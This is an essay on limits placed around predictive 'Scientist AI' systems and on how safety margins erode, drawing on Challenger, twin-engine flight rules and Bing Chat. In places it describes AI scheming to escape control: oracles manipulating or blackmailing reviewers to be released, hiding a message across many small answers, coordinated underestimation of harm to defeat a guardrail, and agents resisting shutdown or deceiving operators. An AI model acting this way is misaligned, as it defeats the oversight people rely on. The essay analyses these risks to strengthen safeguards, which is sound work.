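# Fallback safeguards on predictive AI and how they erode under commercial and usage pressure

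## What limits are placed around an AI that only predicts, and what are they for?

A predictor is an AI system that answers questions with probabilities or forecasts and is not built to pursue outcomes. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who enters the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and gets back a probability of 0.05. The large AI companies mostly build agents, which take a goal from a user, plan the steps and carry them out by writing code, sending email or spending money. Some researchers think predictors alone could provide a good part of what people want from advanced AI, especially in science and medicine, at much lower risk.

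*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, controls more resources and meets no interference. A capable agent may therefore come to resist shutdown or deceive its operators whatever goal it started with, and developers do not know how to specify goals that rule this out. The paper proposes a predictor, Scientist AI, as the alternative. Yoshua Bengio, the paper's lead author, later founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is now building Scientist AI.

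Non-agency is the claim that a predictor has no goals of its own and does not choose its answers to bring something about. If the claim is true, the predictor gains nothing by staying switched on. Developers cannot yet confirm it by looking inside a trained network, so people who propose predictors often add fallback limits, which are safeguards meant to prevent harm even if the claim is false.

### Agency in three parts

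*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send email, query databases and run code. A goal-directed system has preferences, meaning that it favours one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess engine, for example, prefers winning to losing. A program trained in the standard way to sort items into classes has no preferences, though it acquires a preference of a kind if its designers give one class double weight. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning.

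All of these come in degrees, and a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on every one. It follows that removing any one of them greatly lowers the risk, and the approach rests on this claim. An intelligent system with goals but no affordances cannot affect the world, and one with many affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction. Bengio and colleagues had made a stronger claim in 2025, that removing one would be enough to deal with most kinds of loss of control. They still chose to constrain both affordances and goal-directedness because "Redundancy is essential in safety protocols".

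The limit on affordances, meaning the ways a system can affect the world, is weaker than it sounds. A system with none could not give anyone its predictions, so nobody would pay for it. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) points out that an AI that can only answer questions can still affect the world through its answers. A usable predictor therefore needs some affordances, and the fallback limits determine how few it has.

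### The limits and where they come from

These limits are older than LawZero. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave them an early systematic treatment in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), which focused on oracles, AIs that act in the world only by answering questions. They supposed that a superintelligent system might have flawed goals, examined various ways to control it, and found difficulties with them. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

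In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) contrast their project with earlier work on oracles. That work tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed, they write, whereas they want to train a system that is highly unlikely to develop preferences in the first place. The oracle papers rely mostly on containment for safety, because the system may well have bad goals. Since the newer design relies mostly on the system having no goals, its limits are a backup in case something went wrong in training.

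To compare the limits, suppose a water company uses a predictor to estimate how likely a given dose of chlorine is to keep tomorrow's supply safe.

An output limit, sometimes called a bandwidth limit, caps how much information the system may release, per answer or in total. The water company might accept only one probability per question, rounded to two decimal places. That leaves 101 possible answers, or less than seven bits of information, which is too little to hold a persuasive essay, malicious code or a design that no engineer understands. Armstrong and O'Rorke later proposed a stricter version, a low-bandwidth oracle that can only pick from a set of answers believed to be safe. The cap cannot stop a false answer when the stakes are high, since a single bit is enough to report bad water as good. A thousand of these rounded probabilities could also carry about 830 bytes, roughly a long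 paragraph of text, so a cap on each answer does little without a cap on the total.

An access limit restricts who may query the system and for what purpose. The company might admit only its own chemists, and only with questions about water treatment. This prevents misuse, such as an outsider asking how to poison a reservoir. It also helps if the system turns out to have hidden goals, because it then has fewer people to influence and fewer chances to do so. But the limit doesn't stop a chemist with bad intentions or a harmful answer to a permitted question.

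Human review means that a person checks an answer before anyone or anything acts on it. A chemist who sees a recommended dose ten times the usual one will stop and ask why. Such review is limited by the reviewer's own knowledge, which is a problem because much of the appeal of a very capable predictor is that it can give answers people could not have reached themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, adds that some decisions happen too fast for a person to step in, and that reviewers are prone to automation bias, which means trusting the system more than it deserves.

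An oracle could also target its reviewer. Armstrong and O'Rorke list social manipulation, feigned benevolence, blackmail and bribery among the ways an oracle might get itself released, and they credit the list to the 2012 paper. They also mention informal experiments in which a person playing the oracle tried to persuade a person playing the supervisor to let it out, and succeeded surprisingly often. Games between people are weak evidence about machines, but these results do count against the idea that a supervisor can be relied on once warned.

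The last limit is a no-actuator rule, which forbids connecting the predictor's outputs to an actuator. An actuator is anything that turns an output into a change in the world without a further human decision, such as a tool call, a payment or a machine. At the water company, the number appears on a screen and an engineer turns the valve. The rule gives people a chance to notice a bad answer, whether it comes from error or a hidden goal, before it takes effect.

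A ban on actuators also blocks the easiest way of turning a predictor into an agent. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described how a user could write a program that repeatedly asks the predictor what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and reports what happened before asking again. The whole loop behaves like a system with goals, even though the predictor needs none to produce its answers. The ban breaks the loop by preventing the program from carrying out those answers.

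An engineer who always sets the valve to whatever the screen shows closes the loop again by hand, and the rule cannot prevent that. It also cannot prevent people from dropping the rule, possibly at the system's own prompting. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) advises decision-makers to ask whether the task really needs each affordance, and to allow for the possibility that advanced systems will manipulate poorly informed users into granting more.

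### How Scientist AI arranges the parts

LawZero's design starts by rewriting most of the training text as a record of who said what, a process called contextualisation. "The Earth is flat", for example, becomes a note that a particular source wrote this on a particular date. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements go in as plain facts. The network then learns to assign probabilities to statements, and the developers never reward it for the effects of its answers. Under stated assumptions, Bengio and colleagues derive a bound on the probability that such training yields a dangerous system.

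The result is what LawZero's papers call the Predictor. It keeps no memory between queries, which makes it harder to carry out a scheme across many answers. A companion model, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements that bear on a question, and the Predictor assigns a probability to each. (The March 2026 overview calls the Predictor the estimator and the Explainer the generator.) Fornasiere and colleagues expect this to make any goals the Predictor did develop harder to hide, because its reasoning has to pass through statements that people can read.

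The scaffold is ordinary program code that sits between the Predictor and its users. It sends queries to the Predictor and decides what to do with the answers. It contains a guardrail, which withholds an answer or blocks an action judged too likely to cause harm. When a user asks a question, the scaffold first obtains the answer, a probability *q*. It then queries the Predictor about a harmful event *H*, which the designers have specified in advance, once supposing that the system releases *q* and once supposing that it releases nothing. The guardrail compares the two estimates.

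Δ = logit P(*H* | release *q*) − logit P(*H* | release nothing)

The logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). If Δ reaches a threshold the designers have set, the scaffold returns the symbol "noprediction" instead of the number.

In LawZero's example, a user enters the statement that certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the statement a 55 per cent chance of being true. The guardrail estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure will lead to a designated harm, so the user gets "noprediction". If the chance of the same harm without an answer were 1 per cent, releasing the figure would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, a Δ of about 3.7.

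LawZero also places limits on access. Fornasiere and colleagues write that access will have to be restricted and regulated because people could misuse the system. They are optimistic, though, that a public version may need only two constraints. Users could query it only in "fact mode", the form of language used in the training data only for what is known to be true, and they could not ask how agents would behave. The second constraint would stop a user from asking, for example, what an expert chemist would do in their position to make an illegal drug. Another copy of the system would filter out forbidden and dangerous queries.

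If the Predictor turned out to be an agent with a goal of its own, these safeguards would protect less than their number suggests, because the guardrail and the copy that filters queries both rely on the Predictor's estimates of harm. Those estimates would be as suspect as its answers. A bad training run would then be a common cause, meaning a single event or decision that defeats several safeguards at once. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this by defining a dangerous Predictor as one that would cause harm *despite* the guardrail, by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many queries. They argue that training is very unlikely to produce one. The guardrail therefore mainly protects against people who misuse an honest predictor, and is a poor fallback if the predictor itself is dishonest.

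The guardrail also evaluates answers one at a time. Bengio and colleagues note that many releases, each acceptable by itself, could add up to a larger effect, as with the water company's thousand small answers. Whoever deploys the system must check or assume that they do not. The check also relies on the assumption that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. This holds for a chemist who can fall back on last year's method, but withholding an answer carries its own risks for a company that has retired that method. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis.

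This layout does not include human review of every answer or a general rule against connecting the AI to actuators. LawZero wants the Predictor to serve, among other uses, as a guardrail for other companies' agents, where its estimate would decide whether an action goes ahead. That connects the Predictor to an actuator unless a person confirms each decision. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor inside an agentic system, and they put the safety of such systems outside the paper's scope, along with misuse and honest mistakes. Anyone who wants human review and a no-actuator rule would have to add them from older work on oracle AI.

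### Two legs or one

Engineers who build protection systems for reactors and railways write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument can have several legs, lines of support that back each other up but are each meant to stand without the others. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where it was difficult to justify a claim about how likely the software in the main protection system was to fail when called upon. One leg of the safety case drew on the quality of the design process, and the other on direct examination and testing of the finished software.

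Engineers add a second leg to a safety argument because they doubt the first leg's assumptions or its evidence. More evidence of the same kind does not resolve a doubt about the assumptions. Sometimes the legs are deliberately unequal, with an elaborate main leg and a simple one meant only to cover the main leg's serious weaknesses. In the case for a predictor, non-agency is the elaborate leg, which involves a lot of theory about training, and the fallback limits are the simple one. Bloomfield and Littlewood warn that legs are seldom independent, since the same discovery can damage both. The shared Predictor behind LawZero's guardrail is a clear example.

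How much a second leg helps depends on how the two are joined. In a disjunctive argument, the conclusion holds if at least one leg holds. The water company could make such an argument by saying "the predictor is safe if it has no goals or the limits hold". Replacing "or" with "and" would make the argument conjunctive, meaning that the conclusion holds only if every claim is true.

| Does it have no goals? | Do the limits hold? | Argument with "or" | Argument with "and" |
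|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Safe | Safe |
| Yes | No | Safe | Not shown |
| No | Yes | Safe | Not shown |
| No | No | Not shown | Not shown |

Because the two claims are joined by "or", the company can be wrong about one of them and still be safe, which would not be true if they were joined by "and". This makes "or" attractive when one claim is as hard to verify as non-agency.

In this table, "safe" means only safe from harm that the predictor's own goals might cause. A predictor with no goals can still help a poisoner or get a fact about chlorine wrong, so the company needs its limits against those harms whether or not the predictor is an agent.

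Now suppose the limits stop holding. Only the second and fourth rows of the table remain, and in both the verdict under "or" depends entirely on the first column. The argument now rests on a single claim, that the system has no goals. The company can keep printing the same sentence in its safety case, and a reader who does not know how the system now runs will still think the argument rests on two claims.

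There can be good reasons to loosen a limit. Suppose the company at first accepts only a bare probability and later allows a page of explanation with each answer. This is justified relaxation if the company made the change because tests showed that its chemists can reliably spot misleading explanations. In justified relaxation, evidence shows that the margin is no longer needed or that something else has replaced it. Erosion is the weakening of a limit without new evidence that it can safely be weakened, as when the company allows explanations because customers complained that bare numbers were unhelpful. The new setting is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart an inspector needs to know what the company knew when it made the change.

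Several limits can also be lost at once. If the company decides to run its dosing automatically at night, it takes the chemist out of the loop, connects the predictor to a pump and multiplies the number of answers the predictor gives. An ordinary business decision like this seems more likely to remove several limits together than a bad training run does.

The limits around a predictor strengthen the case for its safety only if they last once customers rely on the system and are paying for it. If the limits mostly erode, the case depends entirely on the system not being an agent, and developers need to be far more certain of that than they would with a working fallback.

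## Why are safety margins relaxed in other industries, and when do they hold?

Airlines, shipping companies and space agencies have operated for decades under limits that cost money every day and seem unnecessary on most days. Such a limit creates a safety margin, the gap between how a system normally runs and the point where it becomes dangerous. Some margins have shrunk until people died. Engineers have safely reduced others because they had good evidence that it was safe to do so, and some have stayed in place even though companies wanted to remove them.

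### Two explanations of drift

Jens Rasmussen studied industrial risk for decades at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. His paper *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: bankruptcy, an unbearable workload, and unsafe work. Within it, people have a lot of freedom in how they do their jobs, and they keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of molecules in a gas.

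These variations would mostly cancel out if nothing pushed them in one direction. But managers push for lower costs, which reduces the risk of bankruptcy, and workers discover easier methods, which reduces the risk of overwork. Together, these pressures make people drift towards the boundary of safe work. Safety campaigns counter the drift, but only while somebody keeps them up.

Suppose the water company's chemist is meant to recalculate every dose the predictor recommends. On a busy day she recalculates only the unusual ones, and the water is fine. Her manager notices the job now takes half the time and gives her a second plant to look after. She no longer has time to recalculate every dose, even though nobody decided to drop human review.

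Rasmussen adds that backups are especially prone to this kind of decay. When a system has several defences, breaking one has no visible effect, so nobody learns from it. How close one person is to danger also depends on what other people have done to the other defences. His example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. People in different parts of the operation had made separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and crew working patterns, each trying to save time or money, and none of them could see the whole operation. Fallback limits on a predictor are backups of this kind. If the predictor really has no goals, a company that drops a limit will save money and notice no other effect.

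Rasmussen supports the model with court reports on the disasters at Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a later study, reproduced the drift in a computer simulation. The simulation starts from Rasmussen's assumptions, so it can show that they lead to drift, but it can't show that real workplaces fit them.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation, which she called the normalisation of deviance, in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes this as the process by which departures from an organisation's norms become ingrained in it. In Vaughan's account, NASA engineers repeatedly saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When it came back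 safely, the damage they had just accepted became the standard for judging the next sign of danger. Each step was a small change from the one before, and nobody compared the latest damage with what the original design allowed.

The two explanations differ over what people believe while the margin shrinks. Rasmussen's workers are saving money and effort and may suspect that they are cutting corners, while Vaughan's engineers think they have checked that the risk is acceptable. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her finding that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because the analysis of the damage and the safe return of later flights had convinced people that it was safe to fly. In a later paper, *System Effects*, Vaughan adds that the shuttle came back with anomalies on many parts after every mission, so a damaged seal did not stand out as a warning. If she is right,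 a company's safety limit can erode even when its staff are conscientious and review every change.

### How NASA came to accept burned seals

The shuttle's two booster rockets were made of stacked steel segments. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. The second ring was a backup in case the first failed. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work.

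According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. The original standard therefore allowed no damage.

The backup was in doubt before the shuttle flew. A 1977 test showed that pressure slightly opened the joint instead of closing it, which could lift the second ring off its seat. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". NASA nevertheless classified the joint as having a working backup in 1980, though it acknowledged in the same document that nobody could verify the backup would work once the pressure passed about 40 per cent of its maximum. Marshall withdrew the classification in December 1982. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed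 the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

Meanwhile the first ring, which was about 0.28 inches thick, kept coming back burned.

| Flight | What engineers found | How the programme dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had burned 0.053 inches into a first ring | The top-level review before the next flight did not hear of it |
| February 1984 | Burns in a joint between segments and in a joint at the nozzle | Thiokol calculated that burns could reach 0.090 inches at most, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory |
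| January 1985 | Gas had passed the first ring in two joints between segments, and heat had reached a second ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A first ring at the nozzle had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the second ring had lost 0.032 inches | Managers blamed a leak test at too low a pressure and relied on a stronger one |

The standard had moved from no damage to 0.090 inches of damage, which left a margin of about 5 per cent. Damage on the April 1985 flight was then nearly double the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, explained that the 0.090 figure applied only to a ring that had sealed, and this one hadn't. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, replied that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the other joints should also have been suspect.

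Mulloy responded to the April damage with a launch constraint, a formal requirement to resolve a problem or justify flying with it. He then waived the constraint for every later flight, which he had the authority to do. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem reports, although it had not yet found a fix. Asked why, Thiokol's Brian Russell told the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986 somebody at Marshall marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error. As a result, the constraint did not come up in the final review of Challenger's flight.

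The leak test contributed to the problem. To check that a ring was sealing, technicians pumped air into the joint, and at higher pressures the air blew holes in the putty that protected the rings. As the test pressure at the nozzle joint rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with signs of damage there rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 per cent. Both organisations knew of the link but kept the higher pressure to be sure of passing the test.

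Cold made the O-rings worse at sealing. Thiokol tested this by squeezing O-ring material between metal plates and then moving the plates apart, as happens when a joint opens. At 100°F (38°C) the rubber stayed in contact with the plates. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it still hadn't regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F (−1°C) when it launched on 28 January 1986.

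The night before the launch, Thiokol first advised in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C). Its managers then reversed this advice, although their engineers still objected. The Presidential Commission found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know about the original advice or the objections. The 53°F limit also fits Vaughan's account well. It was the temperature of the January 1985 launch, when hot gas got past two first rings, so even in its cautious advice Thiokol treated that flight as the limit of acceptable experience.

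That evening managers looked only at the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern in their temperatures. When the Commission added the flights without damage, it found that damage had occurred on all four launches at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or above. The engineers had more data than they used, although Columbia Magazine says they lacked the data to persuade NASA that the launch was unsafe. A seal failed, and all seven astronauts died.

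The record supports both explanations. Some engineers plainly had not come to see the damage as normal. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his managers in July 1985 that a failure could kill the crew, and a colleague began a memo that October with the word "HELP!" *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, recounts the Commission's conclusion that managers there had failed to inform senior officials. But silence is not the whole explanation, because a briefing at NASA headquarters in August 1985 covered every earlier case of damage and still concluded that it was safe to keep flying.

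### Relaxations that followed evidence

A US rule long required two-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at their speed on one engine. It was meant to limit how long an aircraft would have to fly on one engine if the other failed. The rule restricted the routes these aircraft could fly over oceans, and as engines improved, airlines pressed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to loosen it.

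The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how the agency gradually let twin-engine airplanes fly farther from an airport. It allowed them to fly up to 75 minutes away in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes more widely in 1985, and 180 minutes in 1988. In 2000 it allowed 207 minutes, but only in the North Pacific and only when weather or airport conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute flight.

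These extensions depended on how often engines shut down, not just on a history of safe flights. For 120 minutes, the combination of aircraft and engine could have no more than about one shutdown per 20,000 engine-hours (0.05 per 1,000). For 180 minutes, the limit was one per 50,000 (0.02 per 1,000). The FAA normally wanted at least 250,000 engine-hours of service before it judged the record. At the stricter limit, that is about five shutdowns, too few to estimate a rate precisely, so it was important that the FAA also investigated the cause of each shutdown and required fixes.

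In FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the proposal that preceded the final rule, the agency explained a newer way of estimating the risk that both engines fail independently on the same flight:

risk index = *L* × *D* × *E*²

Here *L* is the length of the route, *D* the average distance to a diversion airport, and *E* the rate of engine failure, which is squared because two engines have to fail. Reducing the failure rate from 0.05 to 0.02 divides *E*² by 6.25, while extending the longest diversion from 120 to 180 minutes multiplies it by 1.5. If the average diversion grows in the same proportion and the route stays the same length, the index falls to about a quarter, so the aircraft is less likely to lose both engines even though it flies further from land.

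The calculation covers only independent failures. A mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines could cause both to fail, and a low failure rate for each engine is a poor measure of that risk. The final rule therefore restricts doing the same maintenance on both engines during one visit. Approved aircraft also need at least three independent electrical generators, and their cargo fire suppression system must last 15 minutes longer than the longest diversion.

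After giving approval, the FAA tracks engine shutdowns across the world fleet and can order repairs or withdraw the approval if the rate rises above the target. It reports that extended flights rose from under 1,000 a month in 1985 to over 1,000 a day in 2004, while the shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. The agency is reporting on its own programme, but engine shutdowns are easy to count and many outsiders have reason to count them.

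The FAA loosened even this evidence requirement when Boeing introduced the 777, creating a route to approval that did not need the usual years in service. Instead, manufacturers had to meet extra design and testing requirements and report early problems. Whether this relaxation was justified depends on how well ground tests predict failures in the air, which is harder to determine than whether a shutdown rate is below 0.02.

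Biologists relaxed a margin in a comparable way for research on recombinant DNA, which is DNA that researchers have joined from different organisms, usually to grow it in bacteria. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments for fear of creating dangerous microbes, and in February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on conditions for going ahead. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these conditions into guidelines in 1976. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the lab, and the guidelines prohibited some experiments altogether.

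NIH began to loosen the rules within three years. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease had concluded that added genes would not turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into a germ that could cause an epidemic. NIH researchers also tested the danger by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The mice very rarely became infected, and NIH then relaxed the rules further. The evidence was less clear-cut than a shutdown rate, and many of the people asking for looser rules were biologists who wanted to do the experiments. But researchers had tested for the danger they feared, and NIH loosened the rules for one class of experiment at a time while keeping strict ones for others, such as work with genes for potent toxins.

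### Keeping the second pilot

Large airliners fly with two pilots in the cockpit. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone, which could reduce the number of pilots needed on long flights. They took the idea to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which asked for research into whether this would be as safe as the current arrangement.

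*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on interviews, a survey, earlier studies and two simulator experiments. It found that a second pilot does several things that no machine can yet do as well. A pilot takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague is incapacitated, and can pick up subtle signs such as odd inputs or a change in skin colour. A pilot woken in an emergency may think poorly for up to 35 minutes. The report also found no substitute for cross-checking, in which each pilot checks the other's decisions. In one simulated flight, a pilot alone at the controls made a mistake when choosing a diversion airport and corrected it only when the other pilot came back.

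The report gives its authors' opinions and does not bind EASA, but the agency reached much the same conclusion. EASA says that with today's cockpits, a level of safety equivalent to two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". The research did not show that flying alone in cruise is more dangerous. Rutten and colleagues could not assess some of the proposed systems because the manufacturers had not supplied the details. EASA treated this lack of evidence as a reason to keep the second pilot, whereas at NASA the engineers who thought the launch was unsafe had been left to prove it.

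AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) notes that the result was no surprise, since EASA had already written in January that cockpits would have to change first. That month EASA also postponed its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). The margin has held for now. EASA may still give it up, but manufacturers will first have to show that the new technology improves safety with two pilots on board.

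The commercial pressure in this case is also weaker than it seems. Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit unless regulators also let pilots work longer shifts, and found no sign that regulators would. Pilots' jobs depend on the margin too. The International Transport Workers' Federation campaigns against any reduction in cockpit crews, and its *Safety Starts With 2* calls the idea "cost-cutting sold as innovation". No such union would defend a cap on the length of a predictor's answers.

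### Telling erosion from justified relaxation

Five questions separate these cases fairly well.

| Question | Shuttle seals | Twin-engine flights | One pilot in cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did evidence come before the change? | No, engineers found reasons after each burned ring | Yes, against published shutdown rates | Research came first, and was not enough |
| Who decided? | Managers responsible for keeping the shuttle flying | A regulator | A regulator |
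| What replaced the margin? | Nothing | More reliable engines and better backup systems | No adequate replacement for cross-checking yet |
| Did anyone count near misses? | Yes, but managers left out the undamaged flights | Yes, across the world fleet | Researchers recorded errors in simulators |
| Can the change be reversed? | Yes on paper, but managers waived the constraint each time | Yes, the FAA can withdraw approval | Nothing to reverse yet |

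NASA could have given reassuring answers to several of these questions in 1985. It had test data, a formal review before each flight, a record of the damage and a launch constraint. But it had not set a threshold in advance that would have stopped the flights. A twin-engine aircraft with too many engine shutdowns did not get its extension, whereas when a shuttle seal exceeded the calculated maximum, managers explained why the maximum did not apply. So the useful question about evidence is whether any result would have led to a refusal.

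Rasmussen's model may explain why a published figure helps. He recommends making the boundary of safe operation visible to the people working near it. He even thinks working close to a known boundary may be safer than keeping a large margin, because people under pressure will reduce a large margin in ways nobody can predict. If a water company can't explain why it limits answers to two decimal places, it will have trouble defending the limit when a customer asks for three.

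The people who decide whether to relax a safety margin vary in how independent they are. Mulloy both imposed and waived the launch constraint while running the project it would have stopped. The FAA took advice on its 2007 rule from more than 50 representatives of airlines and manufacturers, but also of pilots' unions, foreign regulators and groups supporting the families of crash victims. NIH fell between the two, since it both funded the research and wrote the rules for it.

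A replacement for a safety margin can also erode. For about 40 years, the FAA let suitably trained pilots fly certain small Cessna jets alone, although the aircraft normally required two pilots. The FAA ended this practice in September 2026. Godlewski (2026), in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*, reports that a review had found "widespread noncompliance" with the conditions of the training exemptions. In many cases, the special training that replaced the second pilot was not what the FAA had approved. A company that replaces human review with an automatic check has the same problem, because someone now has to make sure the check works.

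The Cessna case also shows that a regulator can restore a margin after decades, though doing so becomes more disruptive the longer it waits. Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*, reports that the change affected roughly 1,250 aircraft. Every owner who had bought one to fly alone now needed a second pilot. The water company would face a similar problem if it had let its chemists go after switching to automatic dosing, because it might still be able to turn the automation off but would have nobody to take over.

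Predictors differ most from aircraft in whether near misses can be counted. The FAA could learn about the risk of losing both engines from thousands of flights on which only one had failed. A predictor with hidden goals might give no such warning. If it behaved well for as long as its limits held, a year of good answers would look the same whether or not it had such goals. A company can count ordinary errors and cases of misuse, and those counts can justify loosening an access limit or shortening a review. But they do little to show that the limit is no longer needed against a predictor that behaves well only while the limit is in place.

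### The cases nobody investigates

Relaxed safety margins are mostly documented when an accident follows, in commission reports and books, so anyone who learns about margins from these sources will tend to overestimate how dangerous it is to relax them. Rasmussen's examples all have this selection bias, as does the Challenger case.

Studying only accidents can mislead. Suppose 1,000 organisations let a margin erode by relaxing it without evidence, and ten of them have a disaster. Another 1,000 relax a margin with evidence, and one has a disaster. Ten of the eleven accidents would involve erosion, even though 99 per cent of the organisations that let a margin erode came to no harm. The accidents alone also wouldn't show that erosion is more dangerous than relaxing a margin with evidence. If 10,000 organisations had let a margin erode, the same eleven accidents would mean that both groups faced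 the same risk, one in a thousand. NASA's managers made the same mistake when they looked only at the flights with damaged seals.

The bias also distorts estimates of how common erosion is, in both directions. Harmless erosion goes unrecorded, which makes erosion look rarer than it is, but inquiries also overlook margins that stayed in place, which makes it look more common. These cases therefore give no usable estimate of the chance that a limit on a predictor will erode. A handful of contrasting examples also cannot prove that the five questions predict which margins last.

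The objection is weaker against the account of how erosion happens. The memos, waivers and test results on the shuttle's seals date from before the accident. They show that trained engineers, working within a formal review system, went from accepting no damage to the seals to accepting serious damage in about four years. This would still have happened if Challenger had landed safely, though far fewer people would have read about it.

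If most erosion of safety margins is harmless, relaxing the fallback limits on predictors may well be harmless too, since losing a limit cannot release hidden goals in a system that has none. But the limits exist in case a system does have hidden goals, and a good record is weak evidence that it doesn't. The space shuttle, for example, returned safely from all 24 missions before the one that destroyed Challenger.

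## Do limits on output and access last once people depend on the system?

AI companies have limited output and access in their products since at least 2020, and their announcements are a fairly good record of what happened to those limits. The companies set them to prevent misuse or offensive replies, or to protect a business, not to contain a system with hidden goals. The record can therefore show how long companies keep limits that customers dislike, but not whether the limits would work against such a system.

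### Small answers add up

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), another version of the Armstrong and O'Rorke paper, explains how a low-bandwidth oracle would work. It assumes the worst case, in which an arbitrarily intelligent oracle wants to escape and could do so by sending at least one particular message. The designers therefore restrict the oracle to a list of answers that excludes any such message. To draw up a long list, they could estimate the length *K* of the shortest harmful message and allow only shorter messages.

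The strictest limit allows a single question with a yes-or-no answer. This looks safe because people can think through both answers in advance, and neither is likely to get the oracle released. Short answers can still be useful. For example, an oracle could pick which company on a list will have the best-performing shares next week, although investors who hear the answer might bid up the price and make it come true.

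Nobody knows what *K* is, so a cautious designer may have to choose a much shorter list than users want. Suppose the designer trusts only answers of up to five bits, which allows 32 options, but a question has 1,024 possible answers. Getting five bits from each of two oracles would cover all 1,024, but Armstrong and O'Rorke warn that two harmless halves could combine into a dangerous message. They propose checking and rewarding the first answer before asking for the second, which works only if someone can check half an answer.

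They also require that the oracle optimize only for the reward for its next answer, since otherwise it could spread a harmful message over many answers. This is awkward for a fallback limit, because the limit then depends on an assumption about the system's goals.

A cap on each answer also leaves the total free to grow with the number of users. An answer chosen from *m* options carries at most log₂ *m* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries one. If 1,000 users each ask 100 yes-or-no questions a day, the total is

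1,000 × 100 × 1 = 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes,

which is enough for about 2,000 words of English. With the water company's rounded probabilities, the total would be about 83 kilobytes.

These totals are upper bounds. The truth determines most honest answers, so a system could hide a message in them only by getting some wrong or by choosing how to answer close calls. Someone would also have to combine the pieces, and each user sees only 100 bits a day. But a company that feeds every answer into one plan does combine them, and a dishonest system might not need a message if it could tilt thousands of decisions slightly in the same direction.

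A cap on total output across all users would deal with this, but a company that charges by the answer would have to turn away more business as its predictor became more popular. If 10,000 bits a day were safe, 1,000 users could each ask ten yes-or-no questions a day, but 100,000 users could each ask only one every ten days.

### Bing Chat, February to June 2023

Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology, in a limited preview in February 2023. At first, Microsoft did not limit the length of conversations. Within about a week, users reported that long conversations made the chatbot confused or hostile. Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, reports that the chatbot told a journalist it felt "betrayed and angry".

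On 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day, counting a user's message and the reply as one turn. It then raised both limits repeatedly.

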